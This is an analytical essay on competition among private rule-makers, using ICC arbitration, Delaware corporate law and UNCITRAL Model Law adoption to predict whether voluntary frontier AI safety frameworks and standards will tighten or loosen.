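# Competition among private rule-makers and what it predicts for voluntary AI safety standards

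## Private rules in arbitration and in AI safety

In private rule-making, bodies other than legislatures write rules that firms adopt by contract or public promise. Companies settle many of their cross-border disputes under such rules, and the companies that build the most capable AI models use them for much of their safety work. Both fields have several active rule-makers, so the chooser, the person or firm that decides whose rules will apply, has alternatives. Does that freedom make the rules better, worse, or merely alike?

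Each answer is plausible. Rule-makers who compete for users have a reason to fix what users complain about. They have the same reason to drop rules that users find burdensome, including some that protect people who had no part in choosing them. They can also just copy one another. Arguments alone won't settle which is right, so it helps to look at arbitration, which has a record of about a century. Grisel's *Arbitration as a Dispute Resolution Process* traces the modern system to the early 1920s, when traders began taking their disputes to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation in Paris. The ICC took its first cases in 1921 and adopted its first arbitration rules in 1922. The first AI company to publish safety rules of the kind discussed here did so only in September 2023.

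### One contract, from clause to enforcement

Arbitration is the binding settlement of a dispute by private judges whom the parties agree to use instead of a court. Suppose a US company sells mining equipment to a Zambian company. Neither company wants to end up in the other country's courts. Chiann Bao, an arbitrator in Singapore, uses the same two countries to explain this problem in *Mapping International Arbitration* (2026), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine The Practice. To avoid it, the companies' lawyers put an arbitration clause in the sales contract.

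In that clause the two companies name an arbitral institution, an organisation that publishes arbitration rules and administers cases under them for a fee. The ICC, for example, offers a one-sentence model clause that sends all disputes under the contract to one or more arbitrators appointed under its rules. ICC's *Arbitration Clause* suggests that parties may also want to settle the number of arbitrators, the language, the law that governs the contract, and the city and country of the arbitration.

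The choice of city fixes the seat, which is the arbitration's legal home. The law of the seat governs the procedure, and its courts can annul the result. Our two companies pick London because it is neutral and they both trust its courts. The arbitrators can hold hearings in Lusaka or by video, and their decision still counts as a London one. The contract itself might be under New York law, and the institution is based in Paris.

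Three years later the equipment fails and the Zambian buyer claims $10 million. Under ICC's *Arbitration Rules, Mediation Rules* (2026), in force since June, the buyer files a request and pays $5,000, and the seller has 30 days to answer. If the companies agreed on three arbitrators, each side nominates one. The ICC appoints the third, who presides, unless the parties agreed on another method. When the ICC picks the president, it normally avoids anyone who shares a nationality with either side. All three arbitrators must be impartial and must disclose anything that might cast doubt on their impartiality. The ICC body that handles these appointments is called the International Court of Arbitration, but it decides no disputes; it appoints arbitrators and supervises and checks their work. In its statistics for 2025, ICC (2026) reports that the parties selected 58% of arbitrators, the Court selected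 27%, and arbitrators already in place selected the rest.

The three arbitrators hear the evidence and then write an award, which is a binding decision with reasons. They decide by majority, and if there is no majority, the president decides alone. Before they sign, the ICC's Court reads the draft. It can require changes of form and point out issues of substance, but the arbitrators decide the outcome. *International arbitration*, a guide by the law firm Ashurst, reports that the Singapore centre also approves draft awards, while the Hong Kong and London institutions rely on the arbitrators to get the award right. Some users regard the extra check as quality assurance, others as a delay they have to pay for.

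Suppose the buyer wins $6 million. The seller will most likely pay. White & Case and Queen Mary University of London's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), with 2,402 respondents from across the field, found that losing parties generally comply voluntarily, private companies more so than states. This finding rests on practitioners' reports rather than a count of payments, but it fits the incentives, because the seller gains little by refusing. The seller can ask an English court to annul the award. The buyer can take the award to a court in the United States, where the seller has its assets, and under a treaty called the New York Convention, that court will ordinarily enforce it without rehearing the case.

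### What institutions and seats supply, and what they gain

Companies can arbitrate by running the whole process themselves with the arbitrators, but most use an institution. Ashurst cites a 2015 survey whose respondents used one for 79% of their arbitrations over the previous five years. The institution charges a fee and supplies tested rules, appoints arbitrators when the parties can't agree, decides objections to arbitrators, collects the money, and keeps the case moving when one side refuses to take part.

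The ICC's fee scale leads it to compete for a high volume of cases. The ICC charges a declining percentage on each successive slice of the amount in dispute, which comes to about $55,500 on the buyer's $10 million claim. Each arbitrator receives a further $39,000 to $187,000 under a separate scale. A $5 million dispute, the median among the ICC's new cases in 2025, brings the institution about $43,000. Above $515 million the fee is a flat $180,000, so five median cases earn the ICC more than one of the largest. It registered 881 new cases under its rules in 2025. An institution with such a scale needs lawyers to name it in many routine contracts, years before any dispute arises.

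A country that hosts arbitrations supplies a law of procedure and judges who step in only when a case goes wrong. It takes no share of the ICC's fee, but it gains work for its lawyers, trade for its hotels and some prestige. The British government's press release *UK outshines global competitors as Arbitration Act comes into effect* (2025) credits England and Wales with at least 5,000 arbitrations a year and £2.5 billion in fees, and presents a new arbitration statute as a way to stay ahead of Singapore, Hong Kong and Paris. The release is promotional and its figures include purely domestic cases, but it is very clear evidence that the government wants to attract arbitrations.

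These countries compete with many others to host arbitrations. ICC arbitrations in 2025 had seats in 123 cities across 70 countries and territories. France led with 82 cases, followed by the United Kingdom with 78 and the United States with 70. The parties chose the seat in all but 10% of cases, where they failed to agree and the ICC fixed it.

### The AI rules at issue

A safety framework is one kind of rule that AI companies write for themselves. It is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what safeguards it then applies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks it found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

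Most of these frameworks work in the same way. The company describes a capability that would make some severe harm more likely, tests for it as models improve, and promises stronger protection once a model has it. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR examined, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it needs better security against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better barriers against misuse by customers. Eight of the twelve frameworks also set out conditions under which the company would halt development.

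An AI company both writes and chooses its own safety rules, and it can rewrite them whenever it likes. The American seller in the mining contract cannot rewrite the ICC's rules, even if it expects to lose under them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023 to version 3.4, including five in the 3.x series that began in February 2026. Frequent revision doesn't prove that the rules are getting looser, since a company that learns more about a risk should update its rules, but it does mean that a promise in one version lasts only until the next.

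Outside bodies write the other kind of AI safety rule. A standards organisation publishes requirements, a company adopts them, and an assessor (an outside auditor, evaluator or certifier) checks the company and may issue a certificate. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and certification firms audit companies against it. This arrangement looks more like arbitration, because the rules are written by someone other than the user who wants the user's business. One awkward difference is that the AI company usually picks and pays the assessor alone, whereas the ICC needs the agreement of both a buyer and a seller, whose interests will conflict in a dispute.

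As of December 2026, most of these AI safety rules are voluntary, though not all. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Each developer must describe how it sets its thresholds, which leaves it a great deal of discretion over what they are. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI binds only those that choose to sign it. The White House vets new models only for companies that agree to take part, and it had no plans to publish the terms when Forlini (2026) reported on them in August. The accord that company leaders signed with the president in September is also voluntary. Some companies have not kept their promises to write a framework, with no obvious penalty. Twenty companies made that promise at or after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from late 2025, names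 six that had still not published one.

### Alike and strict are separate questions

Convergence means that rival rules become more alike. Strictness is how much a rule demands of those it binds. Rules ratchet up when rivals match each other's stricter rules and the general level rises. Rivals water down their rules when they loosen them, or enforce them less, to attract or keep the parties who choose among them. Convergence doesn't necessarily mean that rules are getting stricter, though people often read it that way, because rules also become more alike when the stricter ones are loosened.

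Two imaginary AI companies each have a rule on how many days outside testers get with a new model before its release. Company A starts at 30 days and Company B at 10.

| What happens | A's rule | B's rule | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 days | 10 days | 20 | 20 |
| B catches up with A | 30 days | 28 days | 2 | 29 |
| Both cut back | 8 days | 7 days | 1 | 7.5 |
| Both tighten, A by far more | 60 days | 12 days | 48 | 36 |

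The rules are most alike in the row where both companies cut back, and there the testers have lost more than 60% of their time. They differ most in the last row, where testers are better off than in any other. Someone who checked only whether each company had a testing rule would have seen no change. Both companies could also water down their rules in ways the table can't show, by keeping 30 days on paper but giving testers a poorer model to work with, or by waiving the rule when a launch is urgent.

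METR's comparison records which elements each framework contains. By that measure the frameworks look rather similar, since all twelve include safeguards on deployment and nine include capability thresholds. The comparison does not rank how high the thresholds are. Anthropic's weapons threshold depends on whether a model gives significant help, while Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If other tools already offer the same help, a model could plausibly cross Anthropic's threshold but not Meta's, even though a tally would show a threshold in both frameworks.

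Ashurst observes that arbitration institutions and their rules are converging, with many of the leading institutions now offering fast-track procedures, emergency arbitrators and early dismissal of hopeless claims. In The Practice, Catherine Rogers, a professor at Bocconi University, calls the rivalry between institutions healthy, because when one becomes more efficient the others have to follow. This is a serious point in favour of competition, and AI standards bodies would probably face the same pressure. But paying users want speed for themselves, whereas outside testing before a release takes an AI company time and much of the benefit goes to people who will never choose a rule-maker.

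A forecast therefore has to start with who chooses the rules and who is harmed when they fail, since a rule-maker loses no business by neglecting people who never choose. The next question is what wins business. Governments may be rewriting their arbitration laws to please users who barely read them, which would undermine the idea that rule-makers compete by offering better rules. The third step is to examine which rules have spread between institutions, the markets where competition for choosers lowered quality, and the quality anchors that maintained it elsewhere. These anchors are outside checks, such as a court that refuses to enforce a bad award. The AI frameworks and the bodies that want to certify AI companies come last, because only their record can show which parts of the comparison fit them.

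## Find out who chooses the rules and who bears the harm

Lawyers have argued for fifty years, mostly about Delaware, over whether competition between rule-makers helps the people the rules should protect. A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Delaware has been the most popular choice for about a century. Companies incorporated there pay the state a franchise tax, which averaged 17% of its tax revenue from 1966 to 2000, and 20% or more in the years since 1992, according to *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014).

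Delaware's legislators therefore have a strong reason to write law that attracts companies. Somebody inside each company chooses where to incorporate, and the debate is about who that is and what they stand to lose.

### Delaware and the two races

The law professor William Cary argued in 1974 that managers choose where to incorporate and pick states whose law favours them. In his account, states rewrite their law to attract managers, and shareholders lose protection. Cary called this a "race for the bottom".

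Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the markets in which companies operate. He argued that if managers pick a state whose law lets them treat shareholders badly, investors will pay less for the shares, and the company will find it more expensive to raise money. It may fail, or a bidder may buy it cheaply and dismiss the managers. Winter concluded that managers who want to keep their jobs will choose laws that shareholders like, and that states will compete to offer such laws in a race to the top.

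Romano agrees with Winter and reads the data as showing that competition has tended to produce the law investors prefer. Her argument depends on an explicit premise that corporate law has no significant effect on anyone except managers and shareholders. That may be roughly true, but AI safety rules exist largely to protect people who are neither the company's owners nor its customers, so the same premise can't hold for them.

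The law professor Lucian Bebchuk identified three kinds of issue on which competition between states works badly, and *Federalism and Takeover Law* (Bebchuk and Ferrell, 1999) restates them. On the first kind, a rule affects managers' private interests enough to matter compared with its effect on the share price. Rules on the second kind directly weaken market discipline, and rules on the third affect third parties.

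Rules that help managers fight off hostile takeovers belong to the first two kinds. In Bebchuk and Ferrell's example, managers own 3% of their company's shares, and an anti-takeover rule would cut the company's value by $100 million. The managers would lose $3 million on their shares, but they would still gain from the rule if their jobs and independence were worth $10 million to them. The takeover threat that Winter describes doesn't stop them, because the rule keeps bidders away. Bebchuk and Ferrell found that US states had protected managers heavily. They contrast this with the British takeover code, which severely restricts such defences even though a self-regulatory body wrote it. Private rule-making can evidently produce strict rules when the rule-maker has reason to care about the people at risk.

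The two camps are closer than they appear. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, notes that Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, prominent believers in the race to the top, agree with Bebchuk that managers regularly choose anti-takeover rules that reduce a company's value. Kahan argues that the direction of the race depends on who holds power inside the company at the time. Owners who are about to sell shares to the public get a lower price if they choose bad rules. Once the company is public, managers who dominate the board can block a helpful move to another state by never proposing it. A harmful move needs a shareholder vote, and large investment funds are unlikely to approve many such moves. Kahan thinks the evidence is almost bound to be inconclusive because the moderate versions of the two theories predict nearly the same behaviour.

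A new test began in January 2024, when a Delaware judge invalidated Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. Some companies then moved to other states. Early in 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which loosened the rules on deals in which a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. Courts used to review such a deal strictly unless both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Now either approval is enough for most deals. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026, according to Legal 500's *“DExit” in Review*.

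*The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compared how shares in the 1,000 largest Delaware companies and the 1,000 largest from elsewhere performed when the bill became public. The Delaware shares did 1.4% worse, a loss of roughly $700 billion. Delaware companies with a class of shares that gives insiders extra votes did 2.3% worse than those without one. In *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, economists at Charles River Associates, made both comparisons among S&P 500 companies and found no discernible effect. They didn't adjust for size or industry, and they call their analysis simple, so they could have missed an effect of 1% or 2%. Khoo and Tallarita's estimate depends on one announcement date, when other news may have moved prices, but it is supported by the fact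 that losses were largest where insiders had most to gain.

Delaware loosened its law while it was losing customers. Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman report that its share of companies going public appears to have dropped from a historical average near 87% to 61.8% in 2025 (*Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). They argue that the yearly franchise tax may be reason enough for many public companies to leave, so the drop doesn't prove that companies found Delaware's rules too strict.

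### The wider market for law

Companies can choose much more than which corporate law applies to them. *The Transnational Law Market, Regulatory Competition, and Transnational Corporations* (Eidenmuller, 2011) gives the hypothetical example of an Italian entrepreneur in Bremen who sets up an English company, borrows under New York law, arbitrates in Switzerland and files for bankruptcy in France. The English Law Society published a brochure to attract such people, and the Germans responded with one called "Law made in Germany".

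Erin O'Hara and Larry Ribstein worked out the theory in their 2009 book *The Law Market*. O'Hara, now O'Hara O'Connor, later applied it to arbitration with Peter Rutledge in *Arbitration, the Law Market, and the Law of Lawyering*. In that paper's summary, demand comes from private parties who want law that suits them. Their local law may be out of date, or an interest group may have written it for its own benefit. A business that operates in many places may want one set of rules for all its contracts. On the supply side, some states compete actively, others just allow parties to choose their law so as not to drive business away, and the rest refuse to honour that choice.

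Few states could rely on franchise fees as Delaware does, so critics doubt that most of them compete at all. Ribstein answered that local lawyers push states to compete, because good law attracts clients and rules that keep out lawyers from other states reserve much of the work for the local bar. But lawyers who earn their living from lawsuits may prefer rules that favour plaintiffs, while those who draft contracts have more reason to want neutral ones.

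People who can choose which law governs them can escape good laws as well as bad ones. O'Hara made this point in Vanderbilt University's *The law market* (2009) and warned that the market as it then worked could limit a government's ability to protect third parties from harmful activities.

### Why two choosers tend to want fair rules

A plaintiff who can choose among courts will go to the friendliest one, so a court that wants more cases has a reason to favour plaintiffs. O'Hara O'Connor and Rutledge argue that an arbitration clause changes this incentive because both parties must agree to it, usually when they sign the contract. An arbitral institution that wants to be named in the contract has to be acceptable to both.

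In the mining-equipment contract, a procedural rule might shift $1 million from the respondent to the claimant in any dispute and add $200,000 in costs, split equally (the numbers are invented). Once the equipment has failed, the buyer knows it is the claimant and would gain $900,000 from the rule. At signing, neither company knows which side it will be on. With even odds, each expects to gain nothing from the transfer and to lose $100,000 in costs, so both reject the rule.

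The two parties are rarely equally likely to be the claimant. A buyer of machinery is more likely to bring a claim, over defects for example, than a seller who has already been paid. If the buyer has an 80% chance of being the claimant, it expects to gain $500,000 from the rule, and the seller expects to lose $700,000. The seller will refuse the rule or ask for a price increase that the buyer won't pay. Because the rule needs the seller's consent, the seller is protected even when both parties can predict who is likely to bring a claim.

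This protection has limits. Parties may give little thought to disputes while trying to close a deal, and in many contracts one side writes the terms and the other can only accept them. The parties can also agree on something that harms everyone else.

Catherine Rogers, who praised competition between institutions in The Practice, had asked in a 2018 keynote whether arbitration was in a race to the top. Her description of the bottom, in Wolters Kluwer's *Is International Arbitration in a Race to the Top?*, includes arbitrators who hide conflicts of interest and take years to decide, and parties who use arbitration to launder money. Joint choice should discourage the first two abuses, since at least one party suffers from them. It does not discourage money laundering, which both parties may want.

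Rogers concluded that commercial arbitration was improving, and she named three preconditions. The market must be dynamic and transparent enough for users to compare what is on offer. Its participants must share a sense of their long-term interest. Regulation must correct the balance when someone's private incentives conflict with that interest. She didn't examine whether arbitration between foreign investors and governments was also improving, but she noted that its participants lack a shared sense of their interest, which could help explain why it might move in a different direction. Her case rests on examples and her own judgement rather than measurement, but the preconditions are useful because they allow for a race to the top or to the bottom.

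Shareholder disputes show that even when the process is still arbitration, much depends on how the parties choose it. SpaceX's bylaws require arbitration of some disputes with its shareholders under certain conditions. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, whose argument appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware’s Newest Dilemma* (2026), expect some states to permit such bylaws because companies want them. They think Delaware will have to respond, even reluctantly. Opponents fear that shareholders will lose litigation rights and that managers will be less deterred from misconduct. Kahan and Rock want Delaware to allow these clauses only in a company's charter, so that a board can't impose them on shareholders by itself. That would restore some of the consent that parties to a commercial contract give from the start.

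### A model with numbers

A small model with illustrative figures shows how the chooser's share of the harm affects the result. Strictness, s, runs from 0 to 10. Compliance costs s²/4, so each extra step costs more than the last. The remaining harm is 5(10 − s), which is 50 with no rule and zero with the strictest one. The chooser pays the full cost of compliance but bears only a share, a, of the harm.

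The chooser therefore prefers the strictness s that minimizes s²/4 + 5a(10 − s). Raising s increases the compliance cost at a rate of s/2 and reduces the chooser's share of the harm at a rate of 5a. These rates are equal at s = 10a, which is the chooser's preferred rule.

| Case | Strictness | Compliance cost | Harm | Total cost | Chooser's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser bears all the harm (a = 1) | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
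| Chooser bears a fifth (a = 0.2) | 2 | 1 | 40 | 41 | 9 |
| Same chooser, no rule at all | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Same chooser, legal floor at 6 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 29 | 13 |

The chooser who bears a fifth of the harm prefers a rule of 2 to the laxest rule, so a rule-maker that offers 0 or 6 will lose this customer to one that offers 2. Competition pulls both laxer and stricter rules towards 2. An observer might therefore report a race to the top in one market and a race to the bottom in another, when choosers in both got what they wanted. Cary and Winter can be read in the same way, as disagreeing about how much of the shareholders' loss falls on the managers.

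A floor at 6 leaves the chooser 4 worse off and reduces the harm to everyone else by 16. It also gives the chooser a reason to lobby against the floor or look for a rule-maker without one. Delaware has long faced a similar outside limit. Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that the state's main competitive pressure comes from the federal government, which takes over big issues or threatens to. That limit can also change. Kahan and Rock report that the federal securities regulator has reversed its long-standing policy against mandatory arbitration of shareholders' federal claims.

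A floor can also be too high. If each step of strictness prevented only 2 units of harm instead of 5, the same chooser would pick a strictness of 0.8, for a total cost of about 19. A floor of 10 would raise that total to 25. This is a fair argument for letting rule-makers experiment, especially when nobody yet knows which safeguards work.

When customers can't easily see how strict a company's rules are, the company expects to bear less of the harm from lax rules, so it chooses laxer ones. Suppose customers would punish a company for lax rules severely enough to make it bear 60% of the harm, so that it would choose a strictness of 6. If they notice lax rules only one time in three, the expected punishment falls to 20% of the harm and the company chooses a strictness of 2, even though customers care as much as before.

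### An arbitration user and an AI company

The model's main unknown is what share of the harm falls on whoever chooses the rules. An arbitration user and an AI company that writes its own safety framework differ on this and on three related points.

| | Arbitration user | AI company with its own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Joint or sole choice | Joint, usually before a dispute | Sole, and open to revision at any time |
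| Share of harm borne | Most of it, between the two parties | Its own losses, while outsiders bear the rest |
| Ability to observe quality | Partial, through experience and lawyers | Good for the company, poor for outsiders |
| Does the rule-maker bind itself? | No | Yes |

On the third point, the AI company looks better placed than the arbitration user, because it knows its own models and can see whether its staff follow the framework. But it is also the party with the weakest reason to demand strict rules. People outside the company may never learn that it skipped a test, whereas a company that loses an arbitration because of a careless arbitrator finds out what happened, and its lawyers may avoid that institution next time.

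The fourth difference is that an AI company doesn't need anyone else to adopt its framework. Delaware and the ICC compete for people to use their rules, but an AI company competes to sell its models, so the usual theory doesn't cover it. If rivals' rules let them test less and release sooner, the company loses more sales by delaying a release to follow its own strict rule. In the model, doubling the cost of compliance would cut the preferred strictness from 2 to 1, even if the harm stayed the same.

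Defenders of voluntary frameworks can reply that AI companies bear a larger share of the harm than this suggests. Business customers lose money when a model leaks their data or damages their systems, and they can switch to a competitor. Staff, who see far more than customers do, can resign over safety. Insurers can raise their prices or refuse cover. A company whose model contributed to a disaster would lose public trust, and both it and its rivals might face new restrictions, which gives the whole industry some of the shared interest that Rogers describes. If these pressures raised the company's share from 0.2 to 0.4, it would choose a strictness of 4 and the total cost would fall from 41 to 34. That reduction is more than half of what the floor at 6 achieves, and it doesn't require legislators to work out where to set a floor.

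This reply is strong for common failures that customers notice, but much weaker for the severe harms the frameworks address. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so one worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of it. A failure also harms a company's reputation only if people find out about it, and weak security may leave no visible sign until someone steals the model. We should therefore expect voluntary rules to be strictest on failures that quickly drive away an AI company's customers, and laxest on rare disasters whose victims mostly have no ties to the company.

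## Test whether better laws win arbitrations

The British government's plan to stay ahead of rival seats with a new arbitration statute works only if the people who choose a seat respond to its arbitration law. If they mostly don't, a country that improved or weakened its law would gain or lose few cases, and something other than competition for users would have to explain what the laws contain.

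The usual reform is to adopt the Model Law, a ready-made arbitration statute that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) issued in 1985 and amended in 2006. It requires courts to enforce arbitration clauses and awards except on a few narrow grounds, rules out appeals on the merits, and lets arbitrators decide whether they have jurisdiction. Countries can alter the text, but UNCITRAL won't list them as Model Law countries if they stray too far from it. More than 75 countries had adopted it by 2020, according to *Unbundling the State* (Allen 2023).

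Rivalry between countries helped the Model Law spread. South Africa's law commission cited the country's regional competitors when it recommended the law in 1998, and an official in Argentina's justice ministry backed adoption partly because Uruguay was moving towards it. These governments hoped for trade and investment as well as arbitrations, so a shortage of new cases wouldn't prove that the reform had failed.

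### Countries that adopted the Model Law

Comparing the number of arbitrations before and after a reform can mislead. A country whose trade is growing will host more arbitrations under almost any statute. It will also have more arbitration lawyers, who may lobby for a new statute, in which case the extra arbitrations led to the reform. In 2004, Christopher Drahozal, a law professor at the University of Kansas, studied new statutes and the location of ICC arbitrations. He surveyed the whole field in *Arbitration by the Numbers* (2006) and concluded that much work remained.

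Michael Allen, a political scientist, has since gathered yearly figures for 1992 to 2019 on where ICC arbitrations were seated and where the parties came from. He compared how these figures changed in countries that adopted the Model Law with how they changed elsewhere in the same years. This removes the effects of lasting differences between countries and of worldwide swings in the number of disputes. He then allowed for economic factors, such as growth, trade and foreign investment, and institutional factors, such as the quality of a country's courts. The table shows his estimates converted into percentages.

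| What Allen counted | Factors allowed for | Change after adoption | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC cases with a seat in the country | None | +55% | +7% to +125% |
| ICC cases with a seat in the country | Economic | +23% | −4% to +59% |
| ICC cases with a seat in the country | Economic and institutional | +26% | −2% to +61% |
| Parties from the country in ICC cases | Economic and institutional | +25% | +9% to +43% |

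More than half of the apparent gain in seats disappears once Allen allows for the economy, as we would expect if growing economies both attract arbitrations and pass new laws. The remaining gain is about a quarter, with a range that includes a small loss. A second statistical method also gave a positive effect, but he couldn't distinguish it from zero. Even if the gain is real, a country that hosts four ICC arbitrations a year would host only one more.

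Allen concludes that the Model Law leads a country's companies to use arbitration more, but doesn't consistently bring arbitrations to the country itself. An earlier working paper, also titled *Unbundling the State* (Allen 2022), reported no evidence of any increase in local arbitrations. But the last two rows of the table show almost the same rise for parties and local arbitrations. The estimate for parties is more precise, but that doesn't establish that the law affects companies' use of arbitration and not the number of local arbitrations.

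He also separated the cases in which the parties chose the seat from those in which the ICC chose it. Adoption was associated with a rise of about 22% in the first group and 54% in the second. The ICC's staff know arbitration statutes far better than most companies do, so they may well respond more to a new one. But both estimates are imprecise, and the cases in which the ICC chose the seat show signs that adopting countries had begun to diverge from the others before their laws took effect.

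All this evidence comes from one institution, which handles unusually large disputes. Catherine Rogers told The Practice that the spread of arbitration to more seats and institutions is "almost impossible to capture statistically or empirically". Allen's study also tests only one package of reforms, and several of the busiest host countries, including France and the United Kingdom, never adopted it.

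Allen's main finding is that after a country adopts the Model Law, its score on an expert-rated index of the rule of law gradually falls compared with other countries, mostly where the courts were weak to begin with. His explanation is that large companies can now avoid the local courts and so stop pressing for better ones, while people who never choose a seat still depend on them. Rogers and Drahozal, by contrast, found in 2022 that adoption was associated with better legal institutions, though only in countries that had already faced arbitration claims from foreign investors. If Allen is right, a law can suit its users very well and still harm third parties, and counting arbitrations would not reveal that harm.

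### American states and the lawyers who draft the contracts

US states also try to attract arbitrations, although federal law leaves them little room to differ. O'Hara O'Connor and Rutledge obtained caseloads from the American Arbitration Association, a large US arbitration provider, for commercial and construction disputes filed between 2007 and 2011. In their main comparison, they examined how 2011 caseloads in the 50 states and Washington, D.C. related to permission for out-of-state lawyers to appear in arbitrations, the presence of a modernised general arbitration act or a special statute for international cases, the presence of a business court, and companies' ratings of the legal climate.

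In their published 2014 paper, O'Hara O'Connor and Rutledge found that liberal rules on out-of-state lawyers may significantly attract business, but that most other legal changes do not. Their 2012 draft had found almost the opposite, with special international statutes associated with larger caseloads and a general relaxation of the lawyer rules having no significant effect. Such a reversal isn't very surprising with only 51 jurisdictions to compare, but it means that neither result is strong evidence.

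Reverse causation is a serious problem here too. The ten states with an international statute in 2011 included California, Texas, Florida and Illinois, which have many disputes and many lawyers who might want such a law. A comparison within a single year can't show whether the statute or the caseload came first. The draft also followed three states over five years, but this gave only 15 observations, and the draft describes the results as "essentially random". Disputes can also arise long after a contract is signed, so one filed in 2011 might come from a contract signed in 1995.

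Still, the published finding makes sense because the lawyers who draft a contract often propose the seat, and their firm loses future work if it can't appear there. A rule that admits outside lawyers therefore appeals to them, whether or not it helps their client. Singapore relaxed its restrictions on foreign lawyers after one of its courts barred a US firm from representing a client in an arbitration there. States may be competing for lawyers' approval as much as clients', and lawyers and clients don't always want the same law.

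### Belgium tries the laxest rule

On 27 March 1985 Belgium barred its courts from annulling an arbitration award, however badly the arbitrators had behaved, if none of the parties was Belgian, lived in Belgium or ran a business from there. The loser could only resist enforcement in whichever country the winner sought it.

Some lawyers admired the idea. *International Commercial Arbitration in Belgium*, an article in the first issue of a Columbia University arbitration journal, said the country had "shown the way". But Hanotiau (1997), in *Survey of a New Statute Amending Belgian Legislation on Arbitration*, judged that the reform seemed to have deterred parties from choosing Belgium, with notable exceptions such as the Eurotunnel arbitration.

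In a law of 19 May 1998, Parliament made annulment available again by default but let parties with no Belgian ties waive it in advance. The 2013 arbitration act kept that option, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Belgium Adopts a New Law on Arbitration* (2013). Amendments in 2024 strengthened the effect of annulment by barring Belgian courts from enforcing an award that a court has annulled, as Chambers' *International Arbitration 2026* (2026) reports.

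The story fits what we would expect when both parties must agree on the seat. A seat that offers no protection against a rigged or careless arbitration may be cheaper and faster, but both parties would have to risk losing unfairly for the benefit of whichever one wins.

The evidence that users reacted this way is thin, however. Bernard Hanotiau, an experienced Brussels arbitration lawyer, hedges his judgement with "it seems" and gives no case counts. Parliament evidently believed something similar, but it may have relied on the same impressions. Another plausible explanation is that foreign lawyers avoided Brussels because they didn't know its law. Global Arbitration News (2017) describes Belgian law before 2013 as a "rather isolated regime", because Belgium had based it on a 1966 European convention that no other country ratified.

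A proper test would compare Brussels' share of ICC seats from about 1980 to 2010 with that of a neighbour that kept annulment, such as the Netherlands, allowing several years for new contracts to produce disputes. Counting how often foreign parties have used the waiver since 1998 would be better still. If many have, the users of the 1980s probably disliked something else about Belgium. If hardly any have, the 1985 law gave users something they didn't want. Until someone runs such a test, the Belgian case is a reasonable illustration that the laxest rule needn't win, but poor evidence that it drives users away.

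### Why users pick a seat

London was the top choice of seat in the 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London and White & Case. London and Singapore each made the top five in all six regions where respondents work. The 2015 survey in the same series asked respondents why they used their most common seats. Timonen and Larkimo report in *Attracting International Arbitrations Through Adoption of Predictable and Transparent National Legislation* that 65% cited the seat's reputation and recognition, 42% the law governing the substance of the dispute, and 33% the particular contract or type of dispute.

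A new arbitration statute can do little about the second of these reasons, the law governing the substance of the dispute, because that is the law of the contract itself. A company that already writes its contracts under English law has an obvious reason to arbitrate in London, where plenty of lawyers and arbitrators know that law. A place's reputation is harder to interpret, because it may reflect decades of good statutes and judgments or just the fact that everyone else goes there.

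Tuuli Timonen and Nika Larkimo argue that statutes matter because parties look for a sound legal framework before they compare hearing rooms and hotels. An old seat such as Paris has met that standard for decades, so a newcomer gains most from reform. Their main example is Hong Kong, which was missing from the preferred seats in the 2010 survey and came third in 2015, after a new statute took effect in 2011. But the Model Law already applied to international arbitrations in Hong Kong, and the new statute extended it to domestic ones. Tokyo fell from fourth place in 2010 to outside the top seven in 2015, although Japan still had its own Model Law statute. Trade, promotion or a different set of respondents could easily produce shifts like these.

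They also ask why so few international cases come to Finland, which is neutral, has a functioning legal system and lies conveniently between east and west. They suggest that Finland adopt the Model Law. Robert Morgan pointed out that Scotland and Ireland adopted it and used it to promote themselves, yet neither Edinburgh nor Dublin became a leading seat. He was commenting on *Is Legal Reform Enough to Succeed in the ‘Battle of the Seats’?*, a 2014 Kluwer Arbitration Blog post by Fernando Dias Simões.

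Dias Simões gives the rival account in that post. He estimates that about two-thirds of arbitrations take place in countries that have not adopted the Model Law. The statute at the seat rarely matters if both sides cooperate and the loser pays, which is what usually happens. Parties also care about travel, cost, language, and whether they can find good arbitrators, interpreters and expert witnesses nearby. And as countries copy each other's statutes, the differences between them shrink.

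Court records offer some support. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Empirical Analysis of National Court Judgements in Commercial Arbitration* (2022) reports that courts confirmed 77% of awards when a party sought to annul them, and enforced 73% of foreign awards, without significant differences in enforcement between countries. Annulment laws vary a good deal, so the similar rates suggest that a different statute may not change the result much. But the figures cover only awards contested in court, and parties may already have avoided the countries where the rates would have been much worse.

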